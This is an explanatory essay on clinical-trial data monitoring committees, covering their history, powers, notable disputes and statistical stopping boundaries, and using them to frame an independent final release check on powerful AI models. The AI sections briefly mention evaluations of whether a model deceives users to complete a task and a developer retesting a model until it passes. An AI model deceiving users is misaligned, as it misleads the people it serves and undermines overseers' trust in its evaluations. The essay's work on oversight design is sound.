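# What clinical trial monitoring teaches about a final go or no-go check on powerful AI

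## What a data monitoring committee is, and what a final AI release check would be

A data monitoring committee (DMC), also called a data and safety monitoring board, is a group of outside experts who watch the results of a clinical trial while it is running. They see how patients on each treatment are faring, which almost nobody else in the trial knows, and recommend that the trial continue, change or stop. Some large medical trials have had such committees since the early 1960s. A final release check would do a comparable job for AI. It would be the last decision point before a company releases a highly capable system, and a body other than the product team could refuse the release.

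A DMC can halt an experiment already under way, but the experiment continues unless the committee objects. By contrast, a company needs a drug regulator's approval before it can sell a drug. A release check would combine features of both. It would take place before release, like a regulator's review, and would examine confidential, unfinished evidence, as a DMC does.

### A trial and the people in it

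*Data and Safety Monitoring in the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial* (Friedman, DeMets and Hardy) describes a trial that compared the drug propranolol with a placebo, an inert look-alike pill, in 3,837 people who had recently had a heart attack. The trial had two arms, one for each treatment, and chance decided which one each patient entered. This randomisation makes the groups alike, apart from chance differences, in age, severity of illness and everything else, including traits that no doctor measured. A large difference in outcomes between the groups therefore suggests that the drug caused it. The trial's endpoint, the outcome by which the researchers had agreed in advance to judge the treatment, was death from any cause.

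A placebo also makes blinding possible, which means that neither the patients nor the doctors treating them know who is taking the drug. Doctors who knew might give the placebo patients extra treatment to compensate, and the arms would then differ in more than the drug.

The propranolol trial ended nine months early because the benefit was clear. Before recommending that it stop, its monitoring committee considered several new statistical methods and what the consent form had told participants.

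Several parties run or watch a trial of this kind, and they differ in what they may know along the way.

| Party | Job | Sees results by arm during the trial? |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Take the treatment | No |
| Investigators | Enrol and treat the participants | No |
| Sponsor | Pays for the trial and is responsible for it | Normally not |
| Steering committee (some trials only) | Advises on the running of the trial; usually includes sponsor staff and investigators | No |
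| Ethics board (in the US, institutional review board) | Approves the trial beforehand and keeps reviewing whether its risks are acceptable | Generally not |
| Reporting statistician | Analyses the unblinded data and presents them to the DMC | Yes |
| DMC | Weighs benefit against harm and makes a recommendation to the sponsor | Yes |

### Why the committee looks and the investigators do not

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for sale, has set out how these committees should work in *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) and in a draft replacement, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). FDA used the example of a new diabetes drug to show why somebody has to compare the trial's arms. People with diabetes already have a higher risk of heart attacks, so a doctor can't tell from a single heart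 attack whether the drug contributed to it. But if 30 participants on the drug have had heart attacks and only 12 on the placebo have, the drug may be raising the risk, and only someone who has both counts can notice this.

To illustrate the ethical side, Susan Ellenberg, a biostatistician at the University of Pennsylvania, imagines an extreme case in *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity* (2012), in which a trial ends with 200 deaths in one arm and five in the other. Critics would say that the difference must have been obvious much earlier, and that many of the 200 deaths could have been prevented. Ethics boards are badly placed to catch such a difference because a large trial may have a separate board for each hospital, and the boards generally see only figures that pool the two arms.

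According to Ellenberg, in early trials the investigators, the funder or a committee the funder chose watched the data, many people knew the interim results, and trials commonly stopped as soon as a difference first reached nominal statistical significance. Early differences are unstable, so stopping at that point produced false positives, conclusions that a treatment works when it does not. Knowing the trend also changes how investigators act. An investigator who has heard that the drug is ahead may recruit different patients or monitor some of them more closely, and the rest of the trial then no longer measures what the first part did.

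Knowing the interim results causes trouble for a sponsor when the trial's design has to change. Ellenberg gives the example of a trial testing whether a drug relieves heart failure. Halfway through, another team reports that a related drug greatly improves survival but does little for heart failure, and the sponsor considers making survival an endpoint in its own trial. If anyone involved in that decision knows how survival is trending in the sponsor's trial, outsiders cannot tell whether the decision was based on the other team's report or on that private knowledge. Even well-intentioned people can reveal results through facial expressions or body language, as FDA observed in 2006. A sponsor that doesn't know the interim results can change the endpoint without raising these doubts.

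For the same reason, most industry trials split the statistician's job between two people. One helps design and manage the trial. The other, the reporting statistician, sees the unblinded data and takes no part in design decisions. The reporting statistician may therefore know the trial less well, and so serve the committee less well. FDA preferred the split but conceded that the older arrangement, in which one person did both jobs, had mostly worked.

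### One cycle of the committee's work

The committee's work starts with a charter, which sets its members, powers and procedure. The charter also sets stopping boundaries, the numerical thresholds that the results must cross before the committee advises a stop. Either the sponsor or the committee writes the charter, and the other agrees to it. In the 2024 draft, FDA asks for every member's documented agreement before the first interim analysis, meaning the first planned look at the accumulating results, and ideally before the first participant enrols. This timing prevents any suspicion that the committee chose its rules to suit the data. But DeMets (2013), in *Data monitoring committees*, complained that charters were turning into something like legal contracts, which committees must follow to the letter even though experience shows that they often cannot.

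The sponsor usually picks the committee's members. There may be as few as three, mostly clinicians who know the disease, with at least one biostatistician. High-risk trials may add an ethicist, and some committees include someone who is not a trial participant but has the disease or a close relative with it. Apart from their fee, members should have no continuing financial tie to the sponsor.

Before each meeting the reporting statistician prepares a report in two parts. The open part combines the trial arms and covers recruitment, dropouts and the timeliness of the data. The closed part gives outcomes for each arm separately. Printed copies often call the arms A and B in case one is lost, and the key identifying them is sent separately. In 2006 FDA disagreed with some people's argument that the committee should not have the key, so that it stays objective. A committee should usually stop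 a trial for harm on weaker evidence than it would need to stop for benefit, and members who do not know which arm is which cannot tell which standard applies.

The meeting begins with an open session, attended by the sponsor, the investigators and sometimes FDA staff, which covers the pooled figures and outside news such as the results of a related trial. Only the members and the reporting statistician stay for the closed session, where the members compare the results between the arms and can ask for further analyses. The chair tries to bring them to a consensus. If they need to vote, the charter specifies who can. The committee's own statistician votes, but the reporting statistician does not, because they are not a member. Crossing a statistical boundary does not by itself decide whether to stop the trial. In *Data Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, DeMets, Furberg and Friedman (2006) gathered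 29 accounts of trials from people who had taken part in them, and concluded from them that no rule or algorithm can replace a committee's judgment.

Most meetings end with advice to continue the trial. The written report to the sponsor can then be as short as FDA's model sentence: "The DMC recommends that the trial continue as designed." The report is kept short because an explanation might reveal the trend in the data. If the committee recommends changing the trial, pausing enrolment or ending the trial, it adds its reasons and only the data the sponsor needs to decide. The committee normally keeps the minutes of its closed session to itself until the trial is over. The sponsor decides whether to take the advice, and the process repeats at the next interim analysis, a year later in some trials and much sooner in others.

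### The Greenberg Report and the FDA guidance

This way of working grew out of heart research in the United States. What was then the National Heart Institute began its first multicentre randomised trials in 1951, but the modern era opened with the Coronary Drug Project in the 1960s, according to *Early methodological developments for clinical trials*, a review of the institute's methods. The institute was unsure how to organise and oversee so large a study, so it commissioned a report. A group led by Bernard Greenberg wrote the report and delivered it to the National Advisory Heart Council in May 1967.

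The Greenberg Report called for an advisory board of senior scientists who knew the field but contributed no data to the study, and for a mechanism to end a study early. FDA later summarised the reasoning as being that somebody had to examine the accumulating data to protect participants, and that people closely involved in a trial might not be fully objective about it. A journal first published the report in 1988, when the practice it described was about two decades old.

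At first, DMCs mainly monitored government-funded trials that aimed to prevent death or serious illness. Drug companies began using them in the 1990s, partly because they were running more trials of that kind and partly because they were running more trials jointly with public agencies that required a committee. By 2006, according to DeMets and colleagues, policies of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, called for a DMC in every phase III trial, the large late-stage kind. FDA regulations require one only for certain emergency research in which patients cannot give consent.

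FDA's guidance of March 2006 and its draft of February 2024 are both recommendations with no legal force, but the draft is firmer in places. FDA described charters as typical in 2006, and wrote in 2024 that all committees should have one. In 2006 it also tolerated sponsors sitting in on closed sessions, provided that the members could meet alone afterwards. The draft limits those sessions to the members and the statistician who presents the data. FDA advised sponsors in 2006 to reserve committees for trials with serious risks or long duration. In 2024 it described the use of committees spreading to smaller trials, rare diseases and whole drug programmes with several trials under one committee.

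FDA has not finalised the draft. In July 2026 FDA's web page for the draft still carried the notice that it "is not final nor is it in effect at this time", and in September FDA still listed the 2006 guidance as final. NIH, meanwhile, proposed on November 2, 2026 to extend its 1998 monitoring policy from clinical trials to all the clinical research it supports, with oversight proportionate to each study's risk, according to CITI Program's *Draft Update to Data and Safety Monitoring Policy*. Comments are due by January 6, 2027.

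### The final release check

In AI, the sponsor's counterpart is the developer, a company that trains the most capable models. A developer releases a model when it lets people outside the company use it. It may open a chat application to the public, or sell access to programmers whose software sends requests to the model on the developer's computers. It may also publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anybody can run a copy. The developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall weights it has published.

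The evidence for a final release check comes mostly from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Some test whether it can find and exploit flaws in software, and others test whether it deceives users when that would help it finish a task. A developer may then use the results in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, to argue that a model will not help a novice make a biological weapon, a developer might claim that novices with the model did no better in a test than novices with a search engine, that the testers tried hard to draw out the model's full abilities, and that filters will catch most dangerous requests after release. Any of these claims could be wrong, and a reviewer can ask for the evidence behind each one.

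The developer's own leadership normally decides on release, after hearing from its safety staff and sometimes from outside testers. Like the funders who monitored their own early trials, it pays for most of the tests, sees the results as they come in and judges what they mean. A final release check would give the power to refuse release to another body, either outside the company or inside it but separate from the product team. That body would have a veto if its refusal were binding, but only an advisory role, like a DMC's, if the developer could set the refusal aside.

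The difference in timing matters most when the reviewers are unsure. Uncertain DMC members can often let the trial run to the next interim analysis, and the extra data may settle the question. The people exposed in the meantime are a known number of participants who signed consent forms. Uncertain reviewers at a release check can order more evaluations, but some of what they need to know, such as how the model behaves with millions of users, some of them malicious, emerges only after they approve the release. Those users, and the people they might harm, have not agreed to take part in an experiment. A drug regulator also decides before the public is exposed, but it normally has data from completed trials in patients.

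A developer can narrow the gap by releasing in stages. The people running the check might first allow a few thousand users, examine how they used the model and what it did, and only then allow more. Each new group of users would resemble a new intake of trial participants, and the check would work much as a DMC does. This works only if the developer hosts the model. Once the weights are public, a later review may still find a danger, but nobody can withdraw the copies.

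## Who decides after the committee has spoken

A DMC can recommend that a trial stop, but the trial continues until someone with the authority to stop it does so. Accounts of famous trials often say that "the committee stopped the trial", which treats four separate powers as one. The first is the power to give advice that someone else may set aside. The second is the power to pause work already under way, and the third is the power to refuse permission for work to start. The fourth is the power to make a disagreement public, which binds nobody but lets doctors, patients and investors judge for themselves.

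| Body | Advise | Order a pause | Refuse permission | Make a disagreement public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMC | Yes | No | No | Not normally; members promise confidentiality |
| Sponsor | Receives the advice | Yes, for the whole trial | Yes, by withholding its money | Yes; it usually announces the results |
| Ethics board | Yes | Yes, at the hospitals it covers | Yes, before anyone enrols | Not normally |
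| Drug regulator | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the trial and later for sale | Within limits that protect company data |

In the United States, a company must apply to FDA before it first tests an unapproved drug in people, and FDA can forbid the trial. Once the trial is running, FDA can impose a clinical hold, an order to suspend it. An ethics board can suspend or withdraw its own approval if participants suffer unexpected serious harm. If each hospital has its own board, a suspension by one board halts the trial only at that hospital. None of these bodies can make a sponsor continue a trial it wants to end.

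### Why the committee only recommends, and why sponsors usually comply

The committee advises because the law holds other people responsible for the trial. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* calls the committee's role "purely advisory" and places final responsibility for a trial's design, conduct and reporting on the investigators and the sponsor. Sponsors can share their authority, and FDA acknowledged in 2006 that many delegate some decisions about a trial to a steering committee or a contractor.

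A sponsor that wants to reject a recommendation to stop for harm faces several difficulties. If it continues and more participants are injured, the participants' lawyers can point to a written warning. Safety advice often calls for changes to the trial's plan or consent form, which need the ethics boards' approval. The boards are therefore likely to hear of the problem and may withdraw their approval of the trial. FDA may hear of it too, because its 2024 draft guidance recommends that sponsors report every committee recommendation about a product's safety, even if the events behind it were not serious, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). FDA can also ask for the committee's minutes after the trial, the law firm Hogan Lovells noted, and by then the sponsor may be asking FDA to approve the drug.

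Committee members can also put pressure on the sponsor by resigning. They can do so without revealing any results, but if several left at once, investigators and ethics boards would want to know why, and the sponsor would struggle to replace them. Keeping the interim results secret also encourages the sponsor to comply, because to argue with the committee it would have to look at the results and lose the advantages of not knowing them.

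Sponsors' compliance is hard to measure because a recommendation that a sponsor ignored would normally stay confidential. Most of the evidence is testimony from people who have served on committees. The biostatistician David DeMets, who has served on them for nearly half a century, told The Washington Post in 2021 that sponsors and investigators rarely present results in a way that contradicts the committee's reading of them. The members of the committee that oversaw US government-funded COVID-19 vaccine trials gave a more specific example in *Data and Safety Monitoring of COVID-19 Vaccine Clinical Trials* (Joffe, Babiker and colleagues). When they asked companies to recruit a more representative mix of participants, the companies did so, and some paused enrolment of groups that were already well represented. Sponsors lose far less by following such advice than by following advice to abandon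 a product.

Most of these pressures depend on someone outside the committee having binding power. If an AI developer appointed an advisory committee where no regulator could forbid the release, it could ignore the committee's advice much more easily than a trial sponsor can ignore a DMC's.

### A divided committee: the Women's Health Initiative

The Women's Health Initiative was a US government research programme that tested, among other things, whether hormone pills prevent heart disease in women past menopause. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), part of NIH, sponsored it. The same committee monitored two hormone trials, which ended very differently.

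The first trial gave 16,608 women either a placebo or a combination of oestrogen and progestin. Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues (2007), who had analysed the unblinded data or overseen the trial for the institute, describe its last weeks in *Monitoring and reporting of the Women's Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials*. In April 2002 the excess of breast cancer among women taking the hormones crossed the boundary for harm. The statisticians ran an extra analysis to check that the excess was not a passing fluctuation. On 31 May the committee unanimously advised stopping. The institute's director, who was at the meeting, accepted the advice, so it made no practical difference who had the final say.

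The second trial tested oestrogen alone in 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy, and its results pointed in several directions. These were the counts at the end of August 2003, when the two arms were nearly equal in size:

| Outcome | Oestrogen | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 166 | 169 |
| Stroke | 144 | 106 |
| Hip fracture | 29 | 57 |
| Invasive breast cancer | 87 | 118 |
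| Women with at least one of the monitored serious outcomes | 623 | 623 |

The difference in strokes was close to the boundary for harm but had not crossed it. The committee met in November, held further conference calls and looked at another three months of data, but could not agree. In NHLBI's *NIH Asks Participants in Women's Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Study to Stop Study* (2004), the institute's acting director, Barbara Alving, said that some members wanted the women to stop taking the pills, while others would have let them continue if a letter clearly told them about the strokes. On the committee's advice, the investigators had already warned participants in both trials by letter about early heart and stroke risks in 2000 and 2001, without giving figures.

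The institute then set up a separate committee to review the results, and on 2 February 2004 NIH decided to stop the pills, at least eight months before the trial was due to wind down. It reasoned that nearly seven years of data showed no effect on heart disease, that the remaining months were unlikely to change the findings, and that healthy volunteers should not have to bear an increased risk of stroke. *Effects of Conjugated Equine Estrogen in Postmenopausal Women With Hysterectomy* (Women's Health Initiative Steering Committee, 2004), the full report, found 12 additional strokes and six fewer hip fractures for every 10,000 women treated for a year.

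Both sides of the committee thought the women should know about the strokes. They disagreed about whether it was right to keep exposing healthy people to a known risk to learn more, and no statistical boundary could have settled that. The sponsor took the more cautious course. It was a public agency with no pill to sell, so its choice is weak evidence of what a drug company would have done. It was also not a detached party, since Ellenberg reports that the institute had at times pressed the committee over its recommendations.

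The split also shows why it matters whether a body has the power to stop something or the power to permit it. Suppose the committee's decisions had been binding and had needed a majority, and its members had divided equally. If the committee had been able to order a pause, the trial would have continued, because there was no majority for stopping. If the trial had needed the committee's permission to continue, the same vote would have ended it. A release check with a veto would need a rule for tied votes, and that rule would determine the outcome in the hardest cases.

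### A sponsor that stopped without advice: CONVINCE

The CONVINCE trial compared slow-release verapamil, a blood-pressure drug, with two standard treatments, a beta blocker and a diuretic. It enrolled 16,602 people at 661 centres in 15 countries. It was supposed to run for at least five years, but the sponsor closed it in 2000, after three years.

Henry Black, the lead author of the trial's main report, told HealthDay that the study "was stopped short, as far as we know, for business reasons" that had much to do with a merger. He added that new people were in charge. Only the monitoring committee knew how the treatments compared, so neither danger nor clear success can explain the closure. Wellbery's *COER Verapamil Is Ineffective in Preventing CV Disease* pointed out that the investigators had by then recorded fewer than a third of the heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths that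 the design called for.

The trial therefore failed to answer its question. Black and colleagues' *Principal results of the controlled onset verapamil investigation* (2003) concluded that the trial had not shown verapamil to be equivalent to the standard treatments. The American College of Cardiology's *Controlled ONset Verapamil INvestigation of Cardiovascular Endpoints Trial* (2010) called the early closure a "major flaw" that made it unclear whether the trial would have shown equivalence if it had run to the end.

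Thousands of people had taken an assigned treatment for years, partly in the hope of helping future patients, and the result was inconclusive. To prevent this, the DMC would have needed a claim on the sponsor's money, perhaps a sum set aside at the start to pay for completing the follow-up. Even a binding veto over continuing the trial would not have helped, because the committee wanted it to continue.

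### A committee that objected: AstraZeneca's vaccine

In March 2021, AstraZeneca announced results from the US trial of the COVID-19 vaccine it had developed with the University of Oxford. The power at issue in this case was publicity. The 11-member committee that Joffe and colleagues describe monitored the trial. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), another part of NIH, had appointed it to monitor all the government-funded vaccine trials. For each trial, the committee advised a group of three, with one representative each from NIAID, the company and a federal agency that funds medical countermeasures.

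On 22 March the company reported in *AZD1222 US Phase III trial met primary efficacy endpoint in preventing COVID-19* (2021) that the vaccine's efficacy was 79%, meaning that symptomatic COVID-19 was 79% less frequent among vaccinated participants than among those who received a placebo. That night the committee wrote to the company and the government agencies to object. The Washington Post obtained the letter, and The Nation Thailand carried the Post's report as *AstraZeneca used 'outdated and potentially misleading' data that overstated effectiveness of its vaccine* (2021).

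According to that report, the 79% came from data collected up to 17 February. The committee at first considered this figure unstable because experts had yet to decide whether many possible cases were really COVID-19. Data up to 16 March gave 75%. The committee then agreed that the company could see the results, but urged it to resolve 33 remaining possible cases, which might lower the figure to 69%. The company published the older, higher figure. The members wrote that "decisions like this are what erode public trust in the scientific process."

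NIAID made the dispute public early on 23 March, in a statement that reported the committee's concern and urged the company to release up-to-date figures quickly (reproduced in Nordic Life Science's *NIAID statement on AZD1222 US Phase III trial data*). The company released them two days later.

| Data | Efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 |
|---|---|
| To 17 February, announced on 22 March | 79% |
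| To 16 March, in the committee's letter | 75%, possibly as low as 69% |
| Primary analysis, announced on 25 March | 76% |

The University of Oxford (2021) reported that the primary analysis included 190 cases of COVID-19, 49 more than the interim analysis. The company could fairly say that the two results were consistent and that its first announcement had identified the 79% as an interim figure. i-Base's *US phase 3 results enable FDA review of the Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccine* accused the committee of undermining confidence in the vaccine with an estimate that turned out to be badly wrong. That criticism is too harsh, because the committee's central figure differed from the final one by only one percentage point, and the 69% was a warning about how far the unresolved cases might lower the estimate.

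It is less clear whether the correction was worth the damage. Three percentage points made little difference to the case for the vaccine, and NIAID's director, Anthony Fauci, still thought the vaccine was very likely a good one. But the committee had watched a company choose the more flattering of two numbers. If the committee had kept quiet, the public would have kept relying on that number until the next analysis appeared.

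The members issued no public statement. They wrote to the bodies they advised, and one of them, a government agency, chose to publish. In an ordinary industry trial, the committee reports only to the sponsor, and the same letter could have gone unpublished. Stephen Evans, a professor of pharmacoepidemiology in London, said at the time that such disagreements occur but people usually settle them in private.

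### Should the sponsor have the last word?

One argument for leaving the decision with the sponsor is that authority should go with responsibility. The sponsor answers to the participants, the regulator and the courts for what happens in the trial. Committee members meet a few times a year, and those on the vaccine committee received $200 a meeting. According to Ellenberg, members already worry about lawsuits, although they only advise. Companies often promise to cover members' legal costs, but the company's lawyers may then run the defence, and their first duty is to the company. Members with binding power would have more reason to worry, and good candidates might refuse to serve. Better insurance would ease that problem, but the sponsor would still have to run a trial on terms it had not chosen.

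Another argument for the present arrangement is that the sponsor knows more. It has results from its other trials, knows of manufacturing problems and talks to regulators, while a committee may see only one study. In the oestrogen trial, NIH brought in additional advisers when the committee could not agree. But a sponsor can pass outside information to the committee, whereas the committee cannot freely share interim results without spoiling the trial. The committee also sometimes has the wider view. When reports emerged in Europe of blood clots after AstraZeneca's vaccine, the US committee could look for similar cases in the trials of several competing vaccines, which no single company could have done.

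The case against letting the sponsor decide is that it has the most to lose from stopping. It has paid for the trial and may have built its plans around the product, while the participants bear the physical risk of continuing. Sponsors do have a reason to stop if a drug is unsafe, since lawsuits and a ruined reputation could cost them more in the end. But those losses are uncertain and years away, whereas the loss from abandoning a product is immediate. In CONVINCE, commercial considerations prevailed even though nobody outside the committee knew whether the drug was working.

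FDA's 2024 draft offers a partial remedy, which is for sponsors to report every safety recommendation to FDA. Sponsors could still reject the advice, but FDA would know about it and could overrule them. The reporting is voluntary except where existing regulations already require it, and it does not inform the public. It would not have corrected AstraZeneca's announcement, which concerned how well the vaccine worked, not whether it was safe.

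## How statistical boundaries tell a committee when to stop

Before a committee advises a sponsor to stop a trial because the treatment works, it has to judge whether chance could have produced the difference between the arms. Stopping boundaries help with that judgment. Most set a threshold for the z-statistic, which compares the observed difference with the differences that chance usually produces.

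Suppose that a sponsor tests a new drug for severe pneumonia in 4,000 patients, half of whom receive a placebo, and counts deaths within 30 days. The committee looks at the results five times, after every 800 patients. In this invented trial the drug does well throughout:

| Look | Patients per arm | Deaths on placebo | Deaths on drug | Drug's lead in deaths | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 79 | 64 | 15 | 1.38 |
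| 2 | 800 | 161 | 128 | 33 | 2.14 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 240 | 192 | 48 | 2.55 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 319 | 257 | 62 | 2.85 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 400 | 322 | 78 | 3.21 |

At the third look, 20% of the placebo patients and 16% of the drug patients have died, a difference of four percentage points. Even if the drug did nothing, chance would make the two arms differ a little. The standard error, here 1.57 points, is the typical size of such a chance difference. Dividing four by 1.57 gives a z of 2.55.

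If a drug has no effect, z lies between −1.96 and 1.96 in 95% of trials. Researchers who test a result once, at the end, call it statistically significant at the 5% level if z falls outside that range. They often report a p-value instead, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. A z of 2.55 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.011. In *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation*, Peto, Pike and colleagues (1976) warned doctors not to read a p-value as the probability that the treatments are equivalent.

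### Why repeated looks mislead

The 5% error rate holds for a single test. A committee that tests at every look gives chance several opportunities to push z past 1.96, and if it stops the first time this happens, no later data can correct the mistake. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gave the probability that two equally good treatments will show a significant difference at least once:

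| Number of looks, each tested at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

With unlimited looks at a trial's data, the probability of a false alarm reaches 100%. About half of these false alarms favour the new treatment and half the old one. Five separate trials would produce at least one false alarm 23% of the time. Five looks at one trial do so less often because each look includes all the patients from the earlier ones, so its result tends to resemble theirs.

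A developer that keeps retesting an AI model until it passes faces the same problem. The statistician Klim McPherson explained the problem to doctors in a two-page journal note in 1974 (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025, *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*). Practice changed more slowly. Pocock reported a survey of 40 cancer trials from the early 1970s, in which 33 investigators had analysed their results while the trial was running. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none.

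### Three ways to set the threshold

The remedy is to require a larger z at each look, so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole trial stays at 5%. A committee planning five looks could divide the 5% equally and test each look at the 1% level, which needs a z of 2.58. But this is stricter than necessary, again because each look includes the data from earlier ones.

To find the exact threshold, statisticians calculate what would happen to a huge number of trials of a useless drug. At the first look, the z values of these trials form a bell curve. They cut off the two tails beyond the threshold, which represent the trials that stop by mistake. They then add the random effect of the next batch of patients to the remaining trials, cut off the new tails, and repeat this through the last look. If all the tails add up to more than 5% of the original trials, they raise the threshold and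 start again.

Many sets of thresholds meet the 5% limit, but some make it harder to stop early than others. The table below compares three well-known designs for five looks. The figures in brackets are the lead in deaths that each threshold would require in the pneumonia trial, where about 18% of all patients die.

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Haybittle–Peto | Pneumonia trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
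| 1 | 2.41 (26) | 4.56 (50) | 3 (33) | 1.38 (15) |
| 2 | 2.41 (37) | 3.23 (50) | 3 (46) | 2.14 (33) |
| 3 | 2.41 (45) | 2.63 (50) | 3 (56) | 2.55 (48) |
| 4 | 2.41 (52) | 2.28 (50) | 3 (65) | 2.85 (62) |
| 5 | 2.41 (59) | 2.04 (50) | 1.96 (48) | 3.21 (78) |

Pocock had proposed the constant threshold a year before the survey report, in *Group sequential methods in the design and analysis of clinical trials* (1977). With this threshold, a trial of an effective drug has a good chance of stopping early, but the last test is harder to pass. Pocock illustrated this with a real trial of two drug combinations for advanced lymphoma. By the end, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other. The z statistic was 2.06, which would have been significant in a trial with one analysis. With five analyses the threshold was 2.41, so the result was not significant, and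 Pocock called it interesting but inconclusive. Many clinicians find such a verdict hard to accept, according to *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook.

O'Brien and Fleming (1979), in *A multiple testing procedure for clinical trials*, set the threshold very high at first and lowered it as the data accumulated. With five looks, the threshold at look k is 2.04 × √(5/k). In the pneumonia trial, this formula requires a lead of about 50 deaths at every look. The drug would have to halve the death rate to build that lead among the first 800 patients, but a much smaller benefit is enough by the end. The lymphoma result, at 2.06, would just have passed the last test, which is one reason to choose the boundary before anyone sees the data.

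The monitoring committee of the propranolol trial used this boundary before O'Brien and Fleming had published it. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, gave two reasons for the choice. The boundary did not require more patients than the trial had already planned to enrol, and it guarded against stopping because of early results, which rest on few deaths and on patients who may not be typical of those who enrol later. The committee had planned to review the data seven times. At the fifth review, the statistic came close to the boundary, and at the sixth it reached 2.82, above the threshold of 2.23.

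The Haybittle–Peto design is simpler still. J. L. Haybittle proposed it in 1971, and Peto and colleagues recommended that a trial continue to its agreed size unless z reached about 3. Some statisticians use 3.5 or a p-value of 0.001 for the early looks instead. Researchers analyse the final data in the ordinary way, with the threshold still at 1.96, so the total error rate rises slightly above 5%. A useless drug produces a z beyond 3 in either direction only 0.27% of the time at any one look, so four early looks add at most 1.1 percentage points.

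The high threshold also means that the number of looks hardly matters. *The REstart or STop Antithrombotics Randomised Trial (RESTART) after stroke* (2018) gives this as the reason that a British stroke trial had no fixed schedule for looks. The disadvantage is that a trial may continue long after the evidence of benefit has become strong.

### Where each design would stop the pneumonia trial

A committee that tested at 1.96 every time would stop the pneumonia trial at the second look. Under Pocock's boundary it would stop at the third look, and under O'Brien–Fleming at the fourth, after the result narrowly missed the boundary at the third. Under Haybittle–Peto the trial would run to the end, because the z-value of 2.85 at the fourth look is below the threshold of 3.

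Every design leads to the conclusion that the drug works, but the delay leads to more deaths. Between the third look and the end, 160 patients die on the placebo and 130 on the drug. If the trial had stopped at the third look and all later patients had received the drug, about 30 of those deaths might not have happened.

Suppose the drug is useless and its lead of 48 deaths at the third look was luck. Slightly more of the later patients die on the drug than on the placebo, so the lead shrinks to 45 at the fourth look and 44 at the end. A committee using Pocock's boundary has already stopped the trial and announced a false positive. With either of the other designs, the trial continues, z falls to 2.05 and then 1.78, and nobody declares the drug effective. Over many trials of useless drugs, Pocock's boundary produces no more false positives than O'Brien–Fleming's, but more of its false positives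 come early, when the committee has less evidence about side effects and long-term results.

A sponsor also has to consider the size of the trial. Stricter tests miss more real effects, so a trial with several looks needs a larger maximum enrolment to have the same chance of detecting a benefit. The textbook chapter includes a calculation for trials with three looks and a 90% chance of detecting the hoped-for effect. These are the results, compared with a trial that has a single analysis:

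| | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum number of patients | 15% more | 2% more |
| Average number if the drug works as hoped | 28% fewer | 20% fewer |
| Average number if the drug does nothing | 14% more | 1% more |
| Chance of stopping at the first look if the drug works as hoped | 39% | 6% |

Adding looks changes these figures less than one might expect. In Pocock's calculations, a trial that needed 168 patients with one analysis would need up to 203 with five looks, but only 115 on average if the treatment worked as hoped. Testing after every pair of patients would raise the maximum to 242 without lowering the average. With the O'Brien–Fleming design, even many looks raise the maximum only slightly. In an example from the lecture notes of LTCC, a London centre that teaches mathematics to doctoral students, the maximum with ten looks is only 4% larger than the number needed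 for a single analysis.

Pocock wrote in 1978 that the statistical advantage of stricter early tests was unclear. Most trial statisticians eventually decided such tests were worthwhile, though according to Gluud and Thorlund this took until the late 1990s or early 2000s. The figures support that choice in most cases. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary, which is stricter early on, keeps most of the reduction in trial size when a drug works and adds almost nothing to trial size when it does not. Pocock's boundary makes more sense if a large early benefit is likely and delay would be deadly.

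### Looking at times nobody planned

The thresholds of Pocock and of O'Brien and Fleming assume a fixed number of equally spaced looks, but committees meet when their members are available. In the propranolol trial, the committee met by the calendar, and deaths did not occur at an even rate. Critics later pointed out that the trial had not quite met the assumptions behind its boundary. It was also unclear what threshold would have applied at an extra meeting between the fifth and sixth looks.

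In response to these problems, Lan and DeMets (1983) proposed a method in *Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials* that treats the permitted error rate, called alpha, as a budget. A trial with a 5% error rate allows 2.5% for wrongly finding the drug better and 2.5% for wrongly finding it worse. Of the 2.5% for wrongly finding it better, a three-look Pocock design spends 1.10 percentage points at the first look, 0.79 at the second and 0.60 at the third. An O'Brien–Fleming design spends 0.03, 0.69 and 1.78 at the same looks.

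Lan and DeMets replaced such lists with a curve, the alpha-spending function, which gives the total alpha that the committee may have spent by any point in the trial. They measured progress by the information fraction, t, which is the share of planned patients whose results are in or, in a trial that compares survival, the share of expected deaths that have occurred. At each look, the statistician reads the permitted total from the curve, subtracts what earlier looks have spent, and calculates the threshold that uses up the remainder. The calculation depends on the timing of past looks but not future ones.

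For a boundary like O'Brien and Fleming's, with a one-sided error of 0.025, the function is

α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(2.241/√t)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a value drawn from the standard bell curve is below x. At the end of the trial, when t = 1, the formula gives the full 0.025. Suppose that the committee takes its first look with half the information in. The square root of 0.5 is 0.707, and 2.241 divided by 0.707 is 3.17. Since Φ(3.17) is about 0.99924, the committee may spend about 0.0015, or 6% of its budget. A useless drug has a 0.0015 chance of producing a z above 2.96, so that is the threshold.

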